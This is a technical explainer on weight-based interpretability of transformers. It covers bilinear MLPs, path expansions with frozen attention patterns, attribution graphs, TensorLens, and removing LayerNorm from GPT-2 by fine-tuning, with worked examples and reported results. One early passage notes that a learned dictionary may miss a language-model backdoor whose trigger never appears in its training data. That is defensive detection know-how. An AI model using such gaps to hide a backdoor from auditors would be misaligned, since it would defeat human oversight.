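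The result depends heavily on the dictionary. For one layer of the 16-layer model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation from two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.28, 0.42, 0.52 and finally 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights were the same each time, so the simple structure depends on both the weights and the chosen directions. An optimistic reading is that better dictionaries find the directions the layer actually uses. The dictionary is still learned from data, though, and if its training text never contains a backdoor's trigger, it may have no direction for the backdoor's effect. The analysis can then miss the backdoor, just as testing on text without the trigger would.

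One can also compute output directions from the weights alone. This involves flattening the weight tensor into a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and applying a singular value decomposition, which ranks the output directions by the size of their coefficients. Pearce and colleagues showed this for a handwritten-digit classifier, where the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a strong horizontal one (mainly 5). They did not report doing the same for a language model.

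Normalization helps this kind of analysis by limiting the error from dropping eigenvectors. After RMSNorm, with the gains merged into the weights, the squared length of the input vector is always $n$, the number of its entries. Dropping some eigenvectors therefore changes the output by at most $n$ times the largest dropped eigenvalue in absolute value. Without normalization, the change would have no limit. The bound is probably loose in a layer with hundreds of inputs, because an input would have to point entirely along the eigenvector with that eigenvalue to reach it.

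Most language models have SwiGLU layers rather than bilinear ones. SwiGLU applies the function $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, with $\beta=1$, to the output of one of its two linear maps. At $\beta=0$ this function is $z/2$ and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues made the MLP layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, bilinear by lowering $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens of further training. They then trained it for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with $\beta$ unchanged. The conversion affects only the MLP layers, so the model keeps its softmax and normalization.

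### A one-layer model with frozen attention

The path expansion that Sharkey derived in 2023 adds attention to the picture. It covers a one-layer transformer without normalization. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $W^h=W_O^hW_V^h$ the OV circuit of head $h$. After attention, the residual stream at position $i$ is

$$u_i=e_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h e_j$$

The bilinear layer multiplies $Lu_i$ by $Ru_i$. Each factor has a part that comes directly from the current token and a part that comes through attention, and multiplying them out gives four kinds of term. In full, the logits at position $i$ are

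$$\begin{aligned}
&W_U e_i+\sum_{h,j}A^h_{ij}\,W_UW^he_j\\
&+W_UD\,(Le_i\odot Re_i)\\
&+\sum_{h,j}A^h_{ij}\,W_UD\,(LW^he_j\odot Re_i)\\
&+\sum_{h,j}A^h_{ij}\,W_UD\,(Le_i\odot RW^he_j)\\
&+\sum_{h,h'}\sum_{j,k}A^h_{ij}A^{h'}_{ik}\,W_UD\,(LW^he_j\odot RW^{h'}e_k)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line contains the paths that bypass the MLP, which Elhage and colleagues already described for attention-only models. The second line is the direct path from the current token into the MLP. This path depends on no other token, so each token in the vocabulary contributes a fixed list of logits through it.

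In the third line, a head brings information from position $j$ to the left side of the bilinear layer, and the current token supplies the right side. The fourth line swaps the two sides. Both lines describe how the current token combines with one attended token, and they can be merged into a single term because only the symmetric part of an interaction matrix counts. In the last line, attention supplies both sides. The two heads can be the same or different, and so can the two positions, so the layer can combine two earlier tokens, such as a first name and a surname.

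Everything in these terms except the attention weights $A$ is a fixed product of weight matrices. One could in principle tabulate the third line for every source token, current token and output token, but even with the story model's small vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, each head's table would have about 69 billion entries, so one would compute only the entries of interest.

The scores before the softmax are fixed too, since each depends on only two tokens, but the attention weights also depend on the other tokens in the text.

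A small example shows what freezing the pattern achieves. Take the bilinear layer from the earlier worked example, whose output for the input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$. Let two tokens have the embeddings $(p,0)$ and $(q,0)$, and let a single head copy the first entry of each attended vector into the second entry of the stream. If the second position gives weight 3/4 to the first token and 1/4 to itself, the MLP receives $(q,s)$ with $s=\tfrac34p+\tfrac14q$. The four kinds of term are then:

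| Path into the MLP | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Current token on both sides | $q^2$ |
| Attention on the left, current token on the right | $3qs$ |
| Current token on the left, attention on the right | $qs$ |
| Attention on both sides | $s^2$ |

Their sum is $0.5625\,p^2+3.375\,pq+2.0625\,q^2$, which is about 11.1 for $p=2$ and $q=1$. With the pattern fixed, the output is quadratic in the embeddings, just as it would be for the MLP alone.

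Adding RMSNorm would change little here if we also froze its scales. Each embedding that goes through a head would then be multiplied by a known factor, and the four MLP terms would share a second known factor.

The number of terms grows with the square of the number of heads. With $H$ heads, each side of the bilinear layer receives $1+H$ contributions, so the MLP has $(1+H)^2$ terms, and another $1+H$ bypass it. A layer with 12 heads therefore has 182 terms. Each head also sums over positions, so at the hundredth token the 12 heads add 1,200 contributions to each side, and the MLP expands into about 1.4 million products.

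Depth makes the problem much worse because each attention layer multiplies the number of paths by $1+H$, and each bilinear layer then adds the square of the number it receives. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has about 5.6 million terms, even without counting positions separately, and a three-layer model has about $5\times10^{15}$. A three-layer attention-only model has 2,197. Sharkey wrote out the one-layer formula and left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". The note includes no experiments on trained models, so it does not show how many of these terms are large enough to matter.

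### Whole models on a single input

A deep model has too many paths to list, but one can measure which paths contribute most to the output on a single input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They didn't use bilinear MLPs in either analysis, but trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the outputs of all the MLP layers with sparse features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

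For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scales at the values that the original model produced. They also add a constant correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs. On that prompt the resulting model matches the original exactly. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, so the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier features $s$,

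$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

with further terms for the token embeddings and corrections. Here $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$. The number $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and OV circuits. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

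One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The graph contains separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the corresponding letters, and from those features to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the heads attend, an effect that a graph with frozen attention patterns can't contain.

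In a bilinear transformer, the same freezing would work without a transcoder. Each MLP is already an exact quadratic polynomial, so holding the attention patterns and normalization scales constant makes the whole model a polynomial in the embeddings. However, contributions come from pairs of features rather than single ones, and the polynomial's degree doubles with every layer.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for structure that doesn't depend on the prompt by computing the direct connections between transcoder features from the transcoder's weights alone. For most features these connections were hard to interpret, because the weights also link many features that never occur together. They then ran 10,000 addition prompts and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as those from features for particular last digits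 to features for the last digit of the sum. This result comes from weights and concerns a full language model that still has softmax and normalization, but the weights belong to a transcoder trained to imitate the model, and the connections leave out attention.

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, freeze even more and don't need a substitute network. They keep the attention patterns and the LayerNorm scales from one input, and they rewrite each activation function as multiplication by the ratio $f(z)/z$, which they also hold constant. Every layer is then a fixed linear map on the whole sequence. If the matrices $\mathcal A$, $\mathcal M$, $\mathcal N_1$ and $\mathcal N_2$ stand for attention, the MLP and the two normalizations, one block of a model that normalizes before each layer is

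$$\mathcal T=(I+\mathcal M\,\mathcal N_2)(I+\mathcal A\,\mathcal N_1),$$

apart from constant terms that come from the biases. Multiplying the blocks together gives a single linear operator for the entire model. It has a coefficient for every pair of an input entry and an output entry, at every pair of positions. For a text of 128 tokens and vectors with 768 entries, that comes to almost 10 billion coefficients, so in their experiments Atad and colleagues computed only the slice for one output position.

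For a ReLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is the same list of ones and zeros that Sharkey called circular, because one can find it only by running the layer on an input. TensorLens keeps this dependence on the input. Its operator contains all of the model's weights but changes from one input to the next, and one cannot tell from the weights alone how the operators for different inputs are related.

To test whether the operator identifies the right tokens, Atad and colleagues masked tokens in the operator's order of importance and measured how much the model's final vector changed. On BERT, which processes text in both directions, the operator's best ranking scored 0.158, while rankings based on combined attention patterns stayed below 0.09. The operator had no clear advantage on models that predict the next token. On Phi-1.5, for example, it scored at best 0.892, compared with 0.934 for a simpler average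 of attention patterns adjusted for values and normalization.

### Explaining where a head attends

A frozen attention pattern shows where a head attended but not why. Anthropic researchers reported that this gap made attribution graphs useless for many prompts. When Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph's main edge ran from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. The graph did not show how the model selected that token to copy, which was the interesting part of the computation.

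Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap by using the fact that attention scores are bilinear before the softmax. Suppose the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ are sums of features with directions $f_b$ and strengths $z_b(i)$ and $z_c(j)$. Then the score is

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{b,c} z_b(i)\,z_c(j)\;f_b^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_c,$$

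plus terms for biases and for the part of each vector that the features don't capture. If the model normalizes the vectors first, one has to linearize that step. The formula is the counterpart of Pearce and colleagues' coefficients for MLP layers, with one feature from each position instead of two from the same position.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, two kinds of pairs dominated the relevant heads' scores, one favouring names in general and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the aunt-and-uncle features on the "Sally" token, only where those heads computed their scores. When they removed these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

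Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Less expectedly, similar features of the word "banana" fed into both answers, and the difference lay in which heads carried them. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23.

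Part of this finding is visible in the weights without using any features. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ were mostly positive for the heads that respond to a match and mostly negative for those that respond to a mismatch. Similar query and key vectors give a high score along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and a low score along one with a negative eigenvalue. However, finding out which heads to check required studying particular prompts.

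Two attention scores determine only the ratio of the two attention weights, so explaining the scores does not by itself explain the attention pattern. One can trace that ratio exactly to pairs of features, but each weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs that lower a competing position's score, but have no automatic way to identify which ones mattered.

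The method also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. The number of routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. This meant giving up the transcoder, so the influence of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer linear. In a bilinear model with frozen scales, it would be quadratic, with coefficients computable from the weights.

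### How much error freezing causes

On the input that supplied the constants, freezing causes no error. The trouble starts when one asks what would happen if the input were different. In the two-token example above, suppose the head's score is $\ln 3$ times the product of the two tokens' numbers. With $p=2$ and $q=1$ the scores differ by $\ln 3$, which gives the weight of 3/4. Changing $p$ also changes this weight:

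| $p$ (with $q=1$) | True weight on first token | Output with frozen pattern | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| −2 | 0.04 | −2.4 | 5.4 |

In the last row, even the sign is wrong. The frozen model still gets most of its information from a token that would receive almost no weight in the real head.

The error doesn't disappear for small changes either. Near $p=2$, the frozen output rises by 5.6 for each unit of $p$, while the true output rises by 7.2, because increasing $p$ also draws more attention to it. A frozen model therefore differs from an ordinary linear approximation, which would have the correct slope.

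Freezing a normalization scale mainly distorts the sizes of vectors. RMSNorm turns both $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$. Freezing the scale at its value for $(3,4)$ would instead turn $(6,8)$ into about $(1.70, 2.26)$, which is twice the correct size. A bilinear layer that follows would then produce four times the correct output.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their frozen models predict the effects of changes inside the real model by altering the activations at one layer in both. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, while the predicted size could become badly wrong. They suspect that the frozen normalization scales are the reason. These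 figures also include the transcoder's own errors, so they don't isolate the effect of freezing. A bilinear transformer would allow a cleaner test because its MLPs need no substitute.

The graphs do better at ranking effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the model. That is good enough for deciding which mechanisms to test, but not for predicting what the model will do on a changed input.

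To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. They think that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending to the name. Frozen patterns prevent this, so a frozen model makes the behaviour look more fragile than it is.

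Atad and colleagues give a mathematical bound on the error of TensorLens. If $\mathcal T_X$ is the operator for input $X$, with its constant terms included, and $F$ is the real model, then for a change $\epsilon$ in the input

$$\|\mathcal T_X(X+\epsilon)-F(X+\epsilon)\|\le\|\mathcal T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\|+\|F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\|,$$

where $\|\mathcal T_X\|$ is the largest factor by which the operator's linear part can stretch a vector. The bound is correct but weak. It limits the error to the largest change that the operator could predict plus the change that really occurs, and any linear map with the right output at $X$ satisfies a bound of this form. Even a prediction in the wrong direction would be compatible with it.

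In another experiment, on the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia, the frozen operators worked better than the bound guaranteed. Atad and colleagues averaged the operators from three examples of a relation, such as professions and their workplaces, and applied the average to new examples. For most relations, the average reproduced the model's answer more often than an existing method based on derivatives did. But that method was designed for vectors in the middle of a model, and here it was applied to the input embeddings. On some relations, such as occupations and typical ages, both methods did little better than chance.

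A comparison on BERT also favours constant attention weights over a derivative of the softmax. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score backwards through the layers and assigns a share to each input word. One version, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the value vectors. Another, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the softmax, using a first-order approximation. The paper compares both with the change in the output when one word at a time is masked. On short film-review sentences, the correlation with this change was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with propagation through the softmax. On full-length reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

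A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but removing a word is a large change. You et al. note that when several scores are large and similar, the attention pattern is flat and its derivatives give little information about individual words, yet removing one of those words can still shift the pattern a lot. Using constant attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers, while the softmax rule could be better in early ones.

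AttnLRP also splits relevance equally between attention weights and values, which CP-LRP does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The ranking also depends on the measure. When You and colleagues removed words in order of importance instead of one at a time, AttnLRP scored slightly higher on the short sentences, 0.83 to 0.79. The best correlation, 0.52, accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the effect of removing a word.

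## Can layer normalization be removed from a trained model by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can remove layer normalization from every size of GPT-2. Researchers replaced each normalization scale with a constant while continuing to train the model. The largest model (1.5 billion parameters) ended with a cross-entropy loss about 0.03 higher than the same model with normalization. Bilinear transformers may be harder to convert, because their MLP layers are much more sensitive than GPT-2's to the norm of their input vector.

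Freezing the normalization scales for one prompt, as in attribution graphs, means fixing them at the values observed at each position of that prompt, whereas removing normalization requires a single number that works at every position of every text.

### Choosing the constant

The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is the division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the vector's entries. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, started from the observation that $\sigma$ doesn't vary much from one text to another, except at a few unusual tokens. One can therefore try to replace it with its average $\bar\sigma$:

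$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot g+b$$

The name FakeLN comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method to the larger GPT-2 models.

Making this replacement everywhere at once breaks the model. Heimersheim found that the loss then stayed far above 20 or the computation overflowed, and further training did not fix this. For comparison, guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The model therefore has to adapt to the constants gradually.

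Heimersheim computed the averages once, from 16 prompts. But $\sigma$ drifts during fine-tuning, so Baroni and colleagues recomputed the average over all tokens in each batch and fixed it only at replacement. For the two largest models, they smoothed the estimate with a running average over batches.

### Converting one layer at a time

Each GPT-2 block has one LayerNorm before attention and one before the MLP, and a final LayerNorm precedes the unembedding. Both studies split the LayerNorm before attention into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values. Heimersheim had noticed that the values were more sensitive to the change, and treating them separately made training more stable.

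The model first trains with all its normalization in place. The procedure then replaces the MLP normalizations one by one, from the first block to the last, followed by those for queries and keys, those for values, and the final one. The loss usually jumps after a replacement, and a few training steps bring it back down before the next one. Each step uses about half a million tokens from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training data. The table gives the steps at which the replacements took place in GPT-2 Small.

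| Replacement | Heimersheim's best run | Baroni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MLP normalizations | 200–420 | 20–42 |
| Query and key normalizations | 440–660 | 44–66 |
| Value normalizations | 680–1,010 | 68–101 |
| Final normalization | 1,040 | 104 |
| Separate constants for unusual tokens | 1,060–1,160 | none used |
| End of training | 1,200 | 300 |

A gradual schedule helps, but its exact spacing seems less important. When Heimersheim replaced every normalization inside the blocks at step 50, the model recovered only to a loss of 3.130, compared with 3.000 for the best schedule. Making each replacement at a different step avoided large jumps in the loss, but the final loss was 3.006, slightly higher than with the best schedule. Baroni and colleagues later found that in some runs they could replace the MLP normalizations, or those for queries and keys, in all layers at once. Only the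 value normalizations always needed gaps between replacements.

### The first token and the stability of training

The first token of a text is the main exception to the rule that $\sigma$ varies little. In the third layer of GPT-2 Medium, the length of this token's residual stream vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, nearly ten times the length of the vectors at other positions. Dividing it by the average $\sigma$ of ordinary tokens would leave it nearly ten times too long.

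Heimersheim therefore used a second, larger constant for the first position. On the value path, the end-of-text token, which marks the boundary between documents, also needed this constant. Late in fine-tuning, the ordinary constant replaced the larger one.

Baroni and colleagues instead trained the model to make the vectors at different positions more alike. They added an auxiliary loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\;\mathbb E\left[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\right],$$

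where $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation at position $s$ of text $b$, measured just before the final normalization, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is an average that excludes the first token and end-of-text tokens, but the penalty applies to all positions. If ordinary tokens have a $\sigma$ of about 10 and the first token has one of 80, the target is 10 and the first token contributes $70^2=4{,}900$ to the average, while the other tokens contribute almost nothing. The penalty thus mostly pushes the first token towards the rest.

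An early version of the procedure without this loss worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. Even with the loss, some runs failed because gradients grew out of control, most often while the value normalizations were being removed. The larger models also needed a lot of tuning to find training settings that worked.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) points out that the auxiliary loss has a target that depends on the current batch, so it encourages equal scales without fixing their absolute size. The paper uses a fixed target instead. It also uses a gate to gradually replace each normalization with a scaling branch that has a learned gain. In all four sizes of GPT-2, this gave losses in the same range as the FakeLN models when the final LayerNorm was kept. Removing the final LayerNorm as well raised the loss modestly in some cases.

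### Merging the constants into the weights

Once every scale is a constant, normalization can be folded entirely into the next layer's weights. The gains and centring already merge into those weights as the matrix $WGC$, and dividing that matrix by $\bar\sigma$ absorbs the scale too. This works for the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP, and the unembedding.

This requires a single constant for all positions. A model with a separate constant for the first token would need two versions of each matrix, one for the first position and one for the rest, so the special cases had to be removed before training ended.

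In a bilinear MLP, both $L$ and $R$ would absorb the constant, so the layer's weight tensor would be divided by $\bar\sigma^2$. With $\bar\sigma=2$, the example layer $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$ would become $\tfrac14x_1^2+x_1x_2+\tfrac14x_2^2$. A LayerNorm bias would add linear and constant terms, which are still polynomial. Softmax would then be the only non-polynomial operation inside a bilinear transformer, and Sharkey's path expansion of a one-layer model would hold without recorded normalization scales.

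### The loss in GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim trained most of the models on about 500 million tokens, which took around two hours on one A100 graphics processor. The best run used 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens. A control model with LayerNorm received the same fine-tuning.

| | OpenWebText loss | Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
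| Without LayerNorm | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |

The model without LayerNorm has a lower loss than the original on OpenWebText, but only because it had extra training on that kind of text. Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.034 on OpenWebText and by 0.050 on the Pile, a more varied collection that also includes code and legal documents. An increase of 0.05 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens falls by about 5%. Heimersheim estimates that a model about a fifth smaller, trained with the same amount of compute, would reach the higher loss.

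In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage from four choices. Random guessing scores 25%, so all three models are weak at this task, and the half-point difference is poor evidence of how much removing layer normalization hurts performance.

### Larger GPT-2 models

Baroni and colleagues used the same kind of control for all four sizes. Their control models trained for the same number of steps with the same learning rates, but kept LayerNorm and had no auxiliary loss. The losses on OpenWebText were:

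| GPT-2 size | Fine-tuning tokens | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Cost against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 157 million | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 259 million | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 310 million | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 413 million | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

XL has about 12 times as many parameters as Small but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens. This is encouraging for larger models, but the token counts come from hand-tuned schedules, and the researchers did not search systematically for the minimum at each size. Fine-tuning XL took 26 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for its control.

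The performance gap between the models with and without LayerNorm doesn't grow with model size in this range. It is largest for Small, at twice what Heimersheim found. Heimersheim's run was almost four times as long, but length alone may not explain the difference, because the gap stayed about the same when Baroni and colleagues continued fine-tuning. The slower replacement schedule or the separate constants for unusual tokens may have helped.

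### Failures on unfamiliar text

On the Pile, the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm depends heavily on which texts are included. Baroni and colleagues made a filtered version by dropping every sequence that contained a token absent from OpenWebText, such as a tab or certain control characters. On this version, the XL model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.399, compared with 2.382 for the control and 2.374 for the original. On the unfiltered Pile, its average loss was 130.

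Three of the 10,000 samples caused almost all of that increase. In one of them, a piece of source code, the loss jumped from 11 at one token to about 600,000 at the next, and stayed above 6,000 at the following tokens. The largest losses reached 5 million. On typical text, the model's loss was close to the original's, with a median of 1.09 per token compared with 1.01.

The original model cannot produce such losses because its final LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that enters the unembedding, which limits how far apart two logits can be. Without normalization, an unusually long vector can spread through the layers and produce extremely overconfident predictions. The three samples contained tokens or combinations of tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning text, so the model had no chance to adapt to them.

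These failures are rare enough that they don't affect most interpretability analyses of ordinary text. They matter more for one of the main goals of weight-based analysis, which is to describe a model's behaviour on untested inputs.

### Direct logit attribution

Without LayerNorm, a logit is an exact sum of contributions from individual parts of the model. The final residual stream vector $r$ is the sum of the outputs of all heads and MLP layers. Direct logit attribution takes one of these outputs, $c$, divides it by the scale observed for $r$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix.

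To check this estimate, one can subtract $c$ from the final vector, normalize again, and see how much the logits change. This change is the component's direct effect:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)-W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

A head's direct logit attribution can differ a lot from its direct effect. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm, the final vector is $(6,8)$, and a head contributed $(3,4)$ of it. Direct logit attribution assigns half of every logit to the head. But without the head, the vector would be $(3,4)$, which RMSNorm turns into the same output as $(6,8)$, so the head's direct effect is zero.

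Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. This figure was 58% in the control model and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm.

The zero follows from algebra, since both measures become the same linear function of $c$ once the scale is constant. The 49% is more informative because it measures the error from freezing only the last normalization in an ordinary model. It shows that estimates made with a frozen scale can be badly wrong about how much an individual head contributes. Heimersheim had argued that freezing probably doesn't hide important behaviour, since the model can adapt so easily to constant scales, and that may still be right about what the model is able to do.

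### Attribution patching

A second common technique did not improve. Activation patching measures how much a model's answer depends on some internal vector. One runs the model on an altered prompt, replaces the vector with the one from the original prompt, and records the change in the output. Because this takes a separate run for every vector, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the changes at once from derivatives:

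$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $a$ is the internal vector and $f$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits. The estimate is exact only if $f$ is linear in $a$. Many researchers suspected LayerNorm was a major source of error.

Baroni and colleagues tested whether attribution patching is more accurate without LayerNorm, using 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work badly. The errors were about as large without LayerNorm as in the control. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, a slight worsening, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining nonlinear operations, GELU and softmax, probably cause the error.

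Bilinear MLPs would remove one of these causes in a useful way. They aren't linear either, but the error of the derivative is a quadratic term that one can compute from the weights. If the symmetric interaction matrix is $Q$ and the input changes from $a$ to $a+d$, the output changes by

$$2\,a^\top Q\,d+d^\top Q\,d.$$

Attribution patching includes only the first term. In the example layer, moving from $(2,1)$ to $(3,1)$ raises the output from 13 to 22. The derivative predicts an increase of 8, and the quadratic term adds the remaining 1.

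### Confidence neurons

Removing LayerNorm also helped confirm an explanation of how GPT-2 adjusts its confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but hardly affect which token the model prefers. Earlier research had suggested that these confidence neurons work through the final normalization by writing a long vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This increases the normalization scale, which moves all the logits closer together.

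Suppose the final vector is $(3,4,0)$ and the unembedding ignores the third entry. If a confidence neuron adds 12 to that entry, the vector's length grows from 5 to 13, so the first two entries after normalization are 2.6 times smaller than they would be without the neuron. A gap of 2 between two logits shrinks to about 0.77, and the first token goes from 7.4 times as likely as the second to 2.2 times. If a constant scale replaced normalization, the neuron would not change the logits.

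Baroni and colleagues found that the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium are the same with and without LayerNorm. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

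A model without working confidence neurons should be overconfident, and the Medium model was. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. But the neurons don't explain all of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm. Disabling them in the control version of GPT-2 Small brought its entropy to the same level as in the model without LayerNorm, yet a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained. Disabling the top three neurons also affected confidence differently in the original XL model than in the smaller ones.

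### Is it still the same model?

The converted GPT-2 models are useful to study in their own right, but findings about them may not hold for the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layer normalization changed how the model represents the first token. That token's vector stays at a length of roughly 300 to 500 throughout the layers instead of growing to 3,600. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues saw the change in length even in runs without the auxiliary loss, so it seems to be part of how the model adapts to constant scales.

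They consider the models similar enough to serve as stand-ins for the originals, but advise caution. Heimersheim likewise didn't know whether findings would transfer, and argued that fully understanding any capable language model, even one nobody would use in a product, would be a major success.

### Removing the gate from an MLP

A similar procedure can remove the activation function from a gated MLP. This is how Pearce and colleagues made TinyLlama's MLP layers bilinear, at a cost of about 0.05 in loss. They lowered the parameter $\beta$ in SwiGLU's activation function $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ at a constant rate, which gives a continuous path from the original layer to the bilinear one:

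| Input $z$ | $\beta=1$ (original) | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0$ (bilinear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −1 |

At the start, the function nearly blocks negative inputs. At the end, it only halves every input, and the weights can absorb that factor. FakeLN instead switches each scale to a constant in a single step. Heimersheim briefly tried mixing the true scale with the constant and slowly increasing the constant's share, but published no results.

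The conversion ran on one GPU and used 400 million tokens, 120 million of them while $\beta$ was falling. This is far fewer than the 3 trillion tokens used to train TinyLlama originally. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule. The difference in loss was still shrinking when training ended, so more tokens might reduce it further. In GPT-2, by contrast, longer training did not close the gap left by removing LayerNorm.

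These results show that fine-tuning can remove either kind of operation with a modest drop in performance, but not that it can remove both from the same model. The converted TinyLlama still has RMSNorm and softmax, and the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm still have GELU and softmax, so none of them is a polynomial transformer.

### Why bilinear layers may be harder

A bilinear MLP depends more on normalization than GPT-2's MLP does, because it has no global Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has a global Lipschitz constant $K$ if

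$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K\,\|x-y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$, so that a change in the input never produces a change in the output more than $K$ times as large. GPT-2's MLP layers have such a constant. The slope of GELU never exceeds about 1.13, and the weight matrices on either side can stretch a vector only by a fixed factor.

The simplest bilinear layer, $z^2$, has no such constant. Moving $z$ from 10 to 10.1 changes the output by about 2, and moving it from 1,000 to 1,000.1 changes it by about 200. SwiGLU has no such constant either, because its activation function is almost the identity for large positive inputs, so the layer approximately multiplies two linear maps. This does no harm when RMSNorm comes before the layer, because all inputs then have practically the same length.

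If every vector is divided by the same constant instead of its own scale, differences in length remain, and a bilinear layer squares them. When a vector's scale is 20% above the average, a ReLU layer without biases gives an output that is 20% too large, while a bilinear layer gives one that is 44% too large. The first token's vector in GPT-2 is nearly ten times as long as the others, so a bilinear layer would make its output almost 100 times too large. The next bilinear layer could square the error again.

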